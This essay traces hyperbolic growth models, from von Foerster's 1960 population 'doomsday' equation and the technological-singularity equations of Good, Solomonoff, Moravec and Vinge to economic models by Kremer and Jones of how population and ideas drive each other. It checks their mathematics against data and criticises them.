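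The reason is the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that follows rising income, schooling and child survival. Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2, according to the German population researcher Frank Swiaczny in wallstreet-online's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. MacEachern puts the world's birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. People began having fewer children long before the equation would have required more than is biologically possible.

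This is almost exactly the cut von Foerster, Mora and Amiot asked for. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult and to need a deliberate mechanism. Ediev observes that people seem to have had their own such mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. Swiaczny explains that the population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now of childbearing age and because people are living longer.

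The theory of coalitions did not account for this. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot assumed that a richer, better-connected humanity would turn its advantages into more people, as it had until then. When parents became able to keep nearly all their children alive, they chose to have fewer. The growth rate fell while the population was still rising, which means that B in the growth equation became negative.

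### Friday, 13 November 2026

On the day, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to the United Nations. The US Census Bureau's projection for July was slightly lower, at 8.2 billion, as reported in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). The formula had predicted that the population would reach 8.3 billion in the summer of 2004. The population is now growing by roughly 0.85% a year. With B at 1.01, the rule for the time left puts the divergence almost 120 years away, further than the 67 years the same equation gave in 1960.

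The formula stayed close to the real population for 33 years after publication, but those years were a poor test of whether growth was hyperbolic. An exponential that started from the same 2.8 billion in 1960 and grew at a steady 2% a year would have given 5.4 billion in 1993, compared with 5.5 billion for the hyperbola. A forecaster with no theory of accelerating growth could have done as well, and the two curves separated clearly only in the years when the hyperbola went wrong. The formula's good fit over those three decades and the three centuries before them did not ensure that it would stay accurate when people changed how they decided how many children to have.

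The economist Javier Birchenall made a similar criticism in *Science* shortly before the anniversary, as the Austrian press reported. He wrote that the mathematics was valid and that population had grown hyperbolically, but that von Foerster had turned a temporary demographic change into a timeless law. He also warned against making the same mistake in the other direction, joking that if Japan's current natural decrease of 0.77% a year applied everywhere for ever, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (The reported figures are inconsistent, because at that rate nearly two million people would still be alive in 3108 and the last would die around 5000.) He extended the warning to technology, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

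The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in von Foerster's native Vienna, marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference". Speakers discussed current dangers, from antibiotic resistance to superintelligent computers, and debated whether predicting a catastrophe helps to prevent it. Some thought it could, citing acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, where alarming forecasts backed by accumulating evidence led governments to cut pollution.

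Von Foerster's warning probably does not belong on that list. Birth rates did fall by about as much as he wanted, and his article in *Science* may have helped make population growth a public issue. But birth rates have fallen in both rich and poor countries, under governments with very different policies, and few of the parents are likely to have read the article.

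## Self-improving machines and the idea of a singularity, 1958 to 1999

The limit on births that rules out the 1960 equation's divergence does not apply to machines. Anyone can copy a trained computer program in minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. If machines could do the research that improves machines, growth might keep speeding up long after human population growth had stopped doing so. Several mathematicians and computer scientists worked on this idea between 1958 and 1999. Some wrote equations that diverge, but the writer who popularized the word "singularity" did not claim that anything would become infinite.

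### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

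Von Neumann's remark is one sentence, paraphrased from memory, and it is easy to read too much into it. Mathematicians call the point where a hyperbola diverges a pole. Near an essential singularity, a function instead comes arbitrarily close to every possible value without settling towards any. If von Neumann meant the technical term, it suits a loss of predictability better than infinite progress, but by "essential" he may just have meant "important". His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* discusses another limit. The industrial revolution had stayed safe by spreading over more and more territory, and in the first half of the twentieth century it began to run out of room. He wrote that this was not a limit on technological progress as such.

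The British statistician I. J. Good connected the idea to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had presented the argument in talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended, but nobody did.

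Good gave no equation and no rate of improvement. He asked who he was to guess what principles the later machines would devise, which is a fair reason for the omission. But without a rate, his argument does not imply unlimited growth. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better than itself, and so on, with the improvement halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first.

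### The sum of shrinking doublings

In his essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave the simplest version of the argument that included a rate. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once programs as capable as human researchers did the research while running on the computers they were improving.

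The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them one year, and the next doubling takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into these four years because this is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, taken in steps. If the researchers benefit from each small improvement as it arrives instead of waiting for a full doubling, the growth equation gives divergence after about 2.9 years. Both results assume that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that only thinking takes time.

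### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff had worked out a fuller version eleven years earlier that included prices and a budget. He attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name, and he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction (Grace Solomonoff, 2026, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*).

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began his calculation at a time when machines can solve problems in science about as well as people. It uses three quantities:

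- c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on machines, which stays constant. R = 1 would buy, in one year at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community.

The community grows each year by the money spent times what the money buys:

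dc/dt = R·x

Computing also gets cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers:

dx/dt = A·c·x

Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

To combine the equations, replace R·x in the second with dc/dt from the first. This gives dx/dt = (A/R)·c·dc/dt. Integrating, with x = 1 when c = 1, gives

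x = 1 + (A/2R)·(c² − 1)

and putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = R + (A/2)·(c² − 1)

Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the other terms and the percentage growth rate is proportional to c. B is therefore 1 again, and the community diverges in finite time for any spending above zero. Solomonoff gave the time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the time less than five times as long. Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.

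The table follows his middle case, R = 0.1, using the exact solution.

| Size of community | Years elapsed | Time for the cost of computing to halve | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years | 5.7 years |
| 4 | 8.1 | 1 year | 2.9 years |
| 8 | 9.6 | 6 months | 17 months |
| 16 | 10.3 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 15 days | 6 weeks |

The first doubling of the community takes 5.3 years, the second 2.8 and the third 1.4. Spending never rises, so all the acceleration comes from the price of computing, which falls faster because more machines are working to reduce it.

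Solomonoff also estimated a date for what he called the "infinity point". He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so machines to match a community of ten thousand people would have cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and put the infinity point in about 2036. This calculation covers only hardware. The machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might be one to fifty years away. In an afterthought, he said that his price for a brain might be 3 to 10 times too low, and that he had probably overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much.

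He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities of this kind usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He was least confident that costs would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut costs by a few more orders of magnitude, but had only "faith" in the rest. He did predict that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

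### Moravec's equations and his doubts about them

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same curve with a model that leaves out money. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, in units that make all the constants equal to 1. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth, like the regular doubling of computer power known as Moore's law.

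If computers do the research and knowledge W grows in proportion to their speed V, then dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, the percentage growth rate of speed is also V, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. In the version Moravec thought most realistic, people keep working and computers add to their work, so dW/dt = 1 + V, which also diverges. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, speed diverges exactly two years after the computers' contribution first equals the people's.

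Moravec then called his own starting assumption, V = e^W, "surely too optimistic" because it treats every innovation as independent. A better sorting method, a simpler processor design and a new kind of transistor do multiply one another's effects. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge also takes computing power.

So he weakened the assumption to find out when the singularity would disappear, and found that it persisted under much weaker assumptions than he expected. It still occurred when speed rose as e^√W, and even when speed rose only as W². It disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any power of W above 1 produces a singularity, which matches the condition B > 0 in the growth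 equation.

In Moravec's model, where speed rises as a power of knowledge, growth diverges in finite time only if 1% more knowledge brings more than 1% more computing power at every level of knowledge. He offered no data on whether it does. He argued for W² by suggesting that the power of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge. The second assumption is about factory output. According to Sandberg, Ray Kurzweil told Moravec and Vinge that a power above 1 was hard to justify in theory.

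### What Vinge meant by the word

Vernor Vinge, whose idea Moravec was trying to put into equations, was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The version most people cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In it, he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He suggested that computers might "wake up", singly or as networks, or that people might become more intelligent through closer links with computers or through biology.

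He made his case for acceleration by analogy. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tries things out in the real world over many generations. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would, he argued, be as great an advance over people as people are over animals, and could create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

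The analogy supports a jump in the rate of progress, perhaps a very large one, but it does not show continuing acceleration, and neither do Henry Adams's figures for coal. The economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge on this point and invited 34 people to comment on the idea, of whom thirteen did, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). A follow-up message, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, objected that most people would accept the idea of such changes over a billion years, but Vinge expected them within a few years and had given no analysis to support that speed.

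In his replies, Vinge wrote that he did not claim anything becomes infinite, and that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggests otherwise. He had borrowed the word from physics, where it marks the place at which a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He claimed that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. Hanson eventually gave up trying to define the idea precisely. In a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted, he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans exist.

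Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity": accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the point when growth begins to slow, and infinite progress. Only infinite progress requires a divergence, and the point when growth begins to slow is nearly its opposite.

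Good's idea belongs under the intelligence explosion. Sandberg lists Vinge under the prediction horizon but notes that his 1993 essay uses several of the meanings at once. The philosopher David Chalmers later defined a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of machines (Chalmers, in *The Singularity*), which also involves no infinity. Solomonoff and Moravec did derive an infinite rate, and Sandberg classes their models under infinite progress. This is consistent with his remark that few, if any, believe in infinite progress, because a model can contain an infinity that its author does not expect to see. Sandberg also complained that people dismiss every kind of singularity as unphysical because they assume it must be the mathematical kind.

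### What faster thinking cannot shorten

In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More objected to Vinge's argument on the grounds that very fast minds would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people and organisations. The same objection applies to Solomonoff's warning that a hundredfold larger research community might produce a century's worth of inventions in a single year. Relativity was one of the advances he had in mind. Einstein finished the general theory in 1915, but astronomers had to wait until the eclipse of 1919 for a convincing test of its prediction about starlight, and thinking a thousand times faster would not have brought the eclipse forward.

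In a modified version of Yudkowsky's sum, thinking takes up 90% of the first two-year doubling, and experiments and manufacture take the other 10%, or about ten weeks. Each doubling in speed halves the thinking time but leaves the time for experiments and manufacture unchanged. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on. Because each one takes more than ten weeks, infinitely many would take infinite time. After four years, when the original sum gives an infinite speed, computers would be about 8 times as fast as at the start.

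By year 10, though, they are about four billion times faster, compared with 32 times if speed had kept doubling every two years. A minimum time per step turns the hyperbola into a very fast exponential. In Solomonoff's table, the cost of computing halves every fifteen days by the time the community has grown a hundredfold, and no chip factory can retool that fast. If the cost could never halve in less than a year, the community would still reach a hundred times its starting size in just under 14 years instead of 11. So this objection rules out infinite growth but leaves most of what Good, Vinge and Solomonoff predicted.

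Proponents have several replies, but these show at most that the delay would be shorter, not that it would disappear. Vinge's analogy implies that simulation can replace many experiments. This is reasonable where people already know the relevant laws, as in circuit design, but much less so where the aim is to discover them. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that some "resistive term" always stops a singularity, Vinge allowed that unforeseen problems might arise, but thought some supposed barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. He also expected superhuman minds to build their own infrastructure before long. Software improvements need no factory, but even a program that improves only itself has to run the new version long enough to test whether it is better.

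Hanson's objection was more damaging because it applies to the rapid growth as well as the infinity. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder. If each doubling in the simple sum takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, minds that are twice as fast need three-quarters of the previous time, and the total rises from four years to eight. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If the work more than doubles, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the machines keep getting faster.

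Solomonoff's second equation is open to the same criticism. It makes progress proportional to the number of researchers, and the computing community had grown enormously in the forty years before he wrote. If the equation were right, the cost of computing should have halved faster and faster over that time, but he described a steady halving time of about four years. He argued that adding machine capacity would help more than adding people, because human scientists communicate through the narrow channel of speech, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything in one another. Doubling the machine's size should therefore much more than double its output. This may be true, but he had no measurements to support it.

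Vinge also considered that research might get harder. He described a future in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", stressed that he was not claiming it was true, and used it to explain how machines might never reach human level. If they did, and hardware then improved at a percentage rate proportional to the effectiveness of the software designing it, hardware power would grow double-exponentially and so remain finite at every date.

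By the end of 1999, the disagreement had come down to how quickly research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and none of these models included a measured rate. In an online exchange about Moravec's equations, *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The more serious problem, according to the reply, was that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

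## How population and ideas can drive each other: economic theory, 1960 to 2001

The research that Moravec's equations left out was about people rather than machines. Its central idea is a feedback in which more people find more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* derived from this feedback the law that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had only fitted to data. Economists also worked out when the feedback would not produce a divergence, and why it stopped working once people grew richer.

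### More people, more ideas

In *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, published the same year as the doomsday article, the economist Simon Kuznets (1960) gave a simpler reason than coalitions for larger populations to do better. He supposed, for illustration, that 0.05% of any population are geniuses. A million people then include 500 geniuses and two million include 1,000, and each one's discoveries can be useful to everybody.

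Kuznets expected twice as many discoverers to find more than twice as much. Progress in chemistry helps physics, and both help physiology, so a group large enough to cover all three fields gains from the connections between them. Creative work also flourishes where many people are in close contact, which he thought was why it had happened mostly in large cities. He considered diminishing returns a remote possibility because the universe is so vast compared with what people know. But even with that much left to find, each discovery might take more work than the last.

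Kuznets called the argument "clearly venturesome" and offered no measure of knowledge to test it. The argument assumes that a growing population educates and equips its new members as well as its existing ones. He thought rich countries could manage this but was less hopeful about poor ones.

Paul Romer's papers of 1986 and 1990 made it part of formal growth theory that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Any number of farmers can use the same method of crop rotation, whereas two families cannot both eat the same sack of grain. A country that doubles its farmers, land and tools can double its harvest with the methods it already has, so if it also finds better methods, the harvest more than doubles. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population gets more from each one.

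In 1965, the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed a different route from population to technology, in which crowding forces farmers to adopt more productive methods when the old ones can no longer feed everyone. Kuznets's inventors need no such pressure. Kremer objected that if need drives invention, people should have put less effort into it as incomes rose, but incomes and technical progress had risen together. This objection applies mainly to recent centuries, because incomes had hardly risen before then. Either route is enough for the feedback between population and technology, because both let a larger population improve its technology faster.

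### From fixed land to a hyperbola

Kremer's simplest model needs three assumptions. The first is about production. Let Y be the world's output, A the level of technology, P the population and T the amount of land:

Y = A·P^(1−β)·T^β

The exponent β is the land share, the fraction of output that landowners would receive as rent in a competitive market. Kremer used one third as a generous estimate, since landlords who took rent as part of the crop usually got less than half. The amount of land never changes, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by P gives income per person:

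Y/P = A·P^(−β)

With the same technology, more people means less income for each, because they share the same land.

The next assumption comes from Malthus. Population grows when income is above some subsistence level m and shrinks when income is below it. If this happens quickly, income stays at m:

A·P^(−β) = m, and therefore P = (A/m)^(1/β)

With a land share of one third, population rises as the cube of technology, so technology twice as good feeds eight times as many people at the same income. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns this into a statement about growth rates:

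growth rate of P = (1/β) × growth rate of A

The last assumption is about invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. With c as a constant,

growth rate of A = c·P

Putting this into the line before it gives

growth rate of P = (c/β)·P

This is the growth equation with B = 1, which is very close to the value von Foerster's group had found. People never become richer in this version of the model, because population growth offsets every improvement.

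Kremer applied the equation to the world rather than to single countries, because ideas eventually spread. This was his reply to the objection that populous countries have often been poor and have invented little. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions made by at least as many people. He also considered the possibility that poor people invent less. If a change in family customs, for example, adds people without improving technology, incomes fall and invention might slow. With a land share of one third, though, invention slows only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In the long run the problem disappears from the model, because better technology causes the population growth and income stays at m.

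### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached about 2% in the 1960s. If technology had improved at a constant rate, unaffected by population, the growth rate would not have tended to rise with population.

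Across 37 intervals, Kremer found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. He got similar results with three other sets of world estimates, and separately for Europe, China and India.

He then estimated the scale exponent, B, from the data. Using data up to 1960 and giving longer intervals more weight, he got 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. At that value, doubling the population would multiply the growth rate by about 2.3. Adding the 1970s and 1980s lowered the estimate to 1.03. When he weighted all intervals equally, he got 0.91 for the data to 1960 and 1.43 for the longer series. These estimates differ by more than the standard error suggests, and Kremer himself advised treating them with caution. But all of them are far above zero, so every version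 of the model diverges if carried forward.

Kremer stopped at 1960 because falling birth rates had probably affected the last two intervals. This is reasonable for testing a theory about subsistence farmers, but a forecast has to include those decades.

The early figures are also uncertain, and other researchers have since criticized them. Kremer pointed out that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he was looking for, which was faster growth in larger populations. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Errors caused by a historian's beliefs about the past need not have this effect. Kremer checked the views of the scholars who had compiled most of his figures and found that they believed in bursts of invention followed by stagnation, not in steady acceleration.

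### Regions cut off by the sea

A correlation over time cannot show that population caused the progress, since many other things changed too. Kremer therefore looked for separate societies to compare. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If each region started with the same technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster.

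By 1500 the order was as he expected. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. The people of Tasmania lacked even some mainland tools, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had forgotten how to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

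Kremer also used the model to predict each region's population density. He gave every region the same starting density, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the growth constant c/β so that the model would give the correct density for the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
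| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no change in population density in Australia and Tasmania over 11,500 years, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate. That estimate is at the low end of the published range, so a higher one would make the error larger. The constant he needed is also more than six times the one from his regressions. With that constant, the Old World's population grows 1.4% a year in 1500, when world population was growing about 0.25%, and becomes infinite in about 1573. Kremer mentioned several possible reasons, including too low an estimate of the starting population. If the starting population is 10 million instead of 4 million, and the whole world is treated as one region, the constant he needed falls by about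 three quarters.

The order of the regions is better evidence than the densities. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. But these odds assume that nothing else favoured large regions. A larger landmass also has more climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and four or five cases are too few to separate the effect of those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The result also depends on ranking Tasmania below mainland Australia, which the densities do not clearly support. Without Tasmania and Flinders Island, the remaining regions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

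Tasmania's lost tools suggest that very small populations have trouble preserving skills, let alone adding to them. The comparison between regions therefore gives some support to the claim that larger populations progress faster. It cannot show how much faster, and many growth laws that never diverge would predict the same ranking.

### The same feedback without a singularity

In 1988, the economist and demographer Ronald Lee combined the theories of Malthus and Boserup in a model that Kremer later built on. Roodman points out that Lee's equations give double-exponential growth and so no singularity. Kremer's changes made a singularity possible again.

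Lee made the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of both, so in the simplest case each doubling of population adds the same amount to its growth rate. In Kremer's basic model, by contrast, each doubling of population doubles its growth rate.

Suppose the only data show a population growing 1% a year when it numbers two billion and 2% a year when it numbers four billion. At least two rules fit these data exactly. Under Kremer's rule, the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, so it reaches 4% at eight billion and 8% at sixteen billion, and the population becomes infinite 50 years after passing four billion. If each doubling instead adds one percentage point, the growth rate is 3% at eight billion and 4% at sixteen billion, and the population reaches about 17 billion after the same 50 years.

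Kremer's rule has the advantage of following from a widely used production function, but economists use that function largely because it is simple. Kremer also reported that an exponential function of the date could, for some rates of increase, explain population growth so well that population added no further explanation. He set this alternative aside because few obvious economic variables had grown in that way. Under it, population would have grown double-exponentially, which involves no singularity, so even the data that gave him an exponent of 1.22 could not exclude a law without one.

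### How hard research can become before the divergence disappears

Kremer's basic model assumes that each invention improves technology by the same percentage, however advanced technology already is. Charles Jones called this assumption arbitrary in a 1992 manuscript, published as an article in 1995. The assumption makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population, but productivity growth did not rise between 1950 and 1990, when world population more than doubled. Kremer allowed that the post-war decades might have been unusual, or that statisticians might have measured technical change badly.

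Jones's more general equation is

dA/dt = c·P·A^φ

The parameter φ describes how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new ideas. If φ is 1, each invention adds a constant percentage to existing knowledge, as in Kremer's basic model. If φ is 0, each adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If φ is negative, the amount itself shrinks as knowledge accumulates.

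To find B, divide by A to get the growth rate of technology, which is c·P·A^(φ−1). As long as people live at subsistence, A = m·P^β, so

growth rate of A = c·m^(φ−1)·P^(1−β(1−φ))

Population grows 1/β times as fast as technology, so its growth rate rises with the same power of P:

B = 1 − (1 − φ)·β

For a divergence, then, φ must be above 1 − 1/β. With a land share of one third, the limit is −2.

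| φ | B if the land share is 1/3 | B if the land share is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

The singularity therefore still occurs even when research gets much harder. With a land share of one third, feeding twice as many people requires technology only 26% better. If φ is 0.5, each person's percentage contribution to technology then falls by about 11%, but twice as many people contribute, so growth speeds up. If φ is −2.1, each person's contribution falls by slightly more than half, which just outweighs the doubling of population. Population growth then slows a little with each doubling, and neither population nor technology diverges in finite time.

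The value −2.1 comes from later measurements of American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. Whether it rules out a divergence depends on the land share. Kremer noted that if buildings and tools count as a separate input that grows along with output, land's share might be only a tenth. With that share, B is 0.69. Applying a value measured from modern research to ancient farmers is also a large extrapolation. If φ had been −2.1 throughout history and the land share one third, the feedback could not explain why population growth accelerated.

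People may also duplicate one another's discoveries, so that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas. If the number of new ideas is proportional to population raised to the power λ, B becomes λ − (1 − φ)·β. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, an early version of an article he published in 2001, Jones (1999) used 3/4 for λ, 1/2 for φ and one third for the land share, which gives a B of 0.58. His condition for technology to raise living standards despite the fixed supply of land is equivalent to B being above zero.

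### Why births stopped following output

In all these equations, population responds to output as Malthus expected. In Europe, that response weakened over time. According to Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1998), population growth accounted for two thirds of the growth of Europe's output between 1500 and 1820. In Western Europe, its share was 40% between 1820 and 1870 and 20% between 1929 and 1990. Output grew faster than before, but a growing share of the gain went into higher incomes instead of more people.

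Kremer explained how accelerating technical progress could itself slow population growth. Technology can improve at any rate, but there is a limit to how quickly people have children. If population can grow by at most 2% a year and land's share of income is one third, population growth can offset technical progress of up to 0.67% a year. Any faster progress raises income per person. Based on studies of modern families, Kremer assumed that people with high incomes have fewer children. Population growth therefore falls while technology is still improving, which, according to a footnote in his paper, prevents the infinite population the model would otherwise predict.

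Jones and the economists Oded Galor and David Weil gave different reasons for the fall in births. In Jones's model, parents who can earn more give up more income when they spend time on children. At first, higher wages lead to larger families because parents can more easily afford necessities. Later, the lost income matters more, and they have fewer children.

Galor and Weil emphasised the speed of technical change rather than the level of income. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, that knowledge goes out of date, and schooling becomes more valuable because it helps people judge new methods. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating each one for longer, and better-educated children speed up technical change further. In this model, faster invention can reduce the number of future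 inventors while making each more capable.

Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for English children born at the start of the nineteenth century to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. These changes fit both Galor and Weil's account and Jones's, because wages and schooling rose together. In both models extra output eventually stops producing extra people, so which one is right makes little difference to the question of divergence.

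### A simulated history

Jones also simulated the process in 25-year steps, starting with 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE. Even when he held the share of output that went to inventors constant, the model produced thousands of years of nearly unchanging income, followed by an industrial revolution and a fall in births. But the simulated population was too large, so he chose a new value of that share for each period to match the historical estimates, and where necessary also lowered productivity, in periods such as the Black Death.

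In the matched simulation, people found about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as at the start. Jones divided this increase into three factors. Population growth contributed a factor of 108, and the boost from earlier discoveries contributed about 4. The remaining factor of 245 came from the larger share of output going to inventors, which he attributed to better property rights and similar institutions. Without the twentieth-century rise in that share, the industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

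Jones chose the shares to match the population data and had roughly as many adjustable numbers as data points, so the close match is not evidence for the model. The factor of 245 is what remains after the other two factors, not a measurement of property rights, and it depends heavily on the value of λ. Kremer had combined the historical record with modern growth rates to get a λ of 1.2 instead of 3/4. With that value, population would account for a factor of about 1,800, leaving a factor of about 15 for institutions.

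If Jones's division is roughly right, though, much of the past acceleration cannot happen again. In his simulation, the share of output going to inventors rose more than a thousandfold, from 0.003% to 5%. It can rise at most another twentyfold, because it cannot exceed 100%.

The simulation's forecasts are less convincing than its account of the past. In the simulation, population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years later than it really did, and the population levels off at more than 25 billion. Jones himself pointed out that with φ at 0 instead of 0.5, it levels off at more than 250 billion.

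### Growth after the feedback breaks

Once population no longer depends on output, the same research equation behaves very differently. Suppose population grows at a constant rate n for reasons of its own. The growth rate of technology is c·P/A^(1−φ), which stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. For φ below 1, this gives

long-run growth rate of technology = n/(1 − φ)

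If population grows 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year when φ is 0.5 and 0.32% a year when φ is −2.1. Both are ordinary exponential growth. But if parents respond to extra output by having more children, a φ of 0.5 gives a B of 0.83 and therefore a divergence, even though research is no easier than before.

If population stops growing, technical progress slows. With φ at 0.5 and technology improving 2% a year when the population levels off, the rate falls to 1% after a century and to 0.67% after two. Technology still improves without limit, but more slowly than any exponential. Jones assumed that both birth and death rates eventually approach zero, so growth in his simulation also fades. Galor and Weil made no firm prediction about population in rich societies. In their model, a constant population gives steady growth, while a shrinking one gradually slows technical progress.

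For technology to diverge without a growing population, φ must be above 1, so that discoveries speed up later ones enough to keep raising the growth rate. Kremer considered an extreme case where population has no effect on technology and φ is about 4. This would explain the long record of population as well as his own model does. But technology roughly doubled in the post-war decades, which with φ at 4 should have raised its growth rate eightfold, and nothing close to that happened. A value only slightly above 1 is harder to exclude on these grounds. With φ at 1.1 and progress of 2% a year, the divergence would be 500 years away, and the growth rate would take half a century to reach 2.2%. However, the number of potential researchers was also rising after the war, which should have raised the growth rate further, but the rate did not rise.

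## Fitting curves to population and output, since 1996

By the mid-1990s the world's population had fallen below the 1960 curve, and economists had explained why. Around then, physicists took up the curve again. They thought a pattern lasting centuries must reflect some underlying law. Some changed the equation so that the predicted population stayed finite, and others looked for the same shape in output and stock prices.

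### Kapitza's added generation

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza published the first of these repairs in 1996. In the original equation with B = 1, the population gains C/(t_c − t)² people a year, where C is a constant. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, a critical review, reports that Kapitza added a fixed time τ:

dN/dt = C / [(t_c − t)² + τ²]
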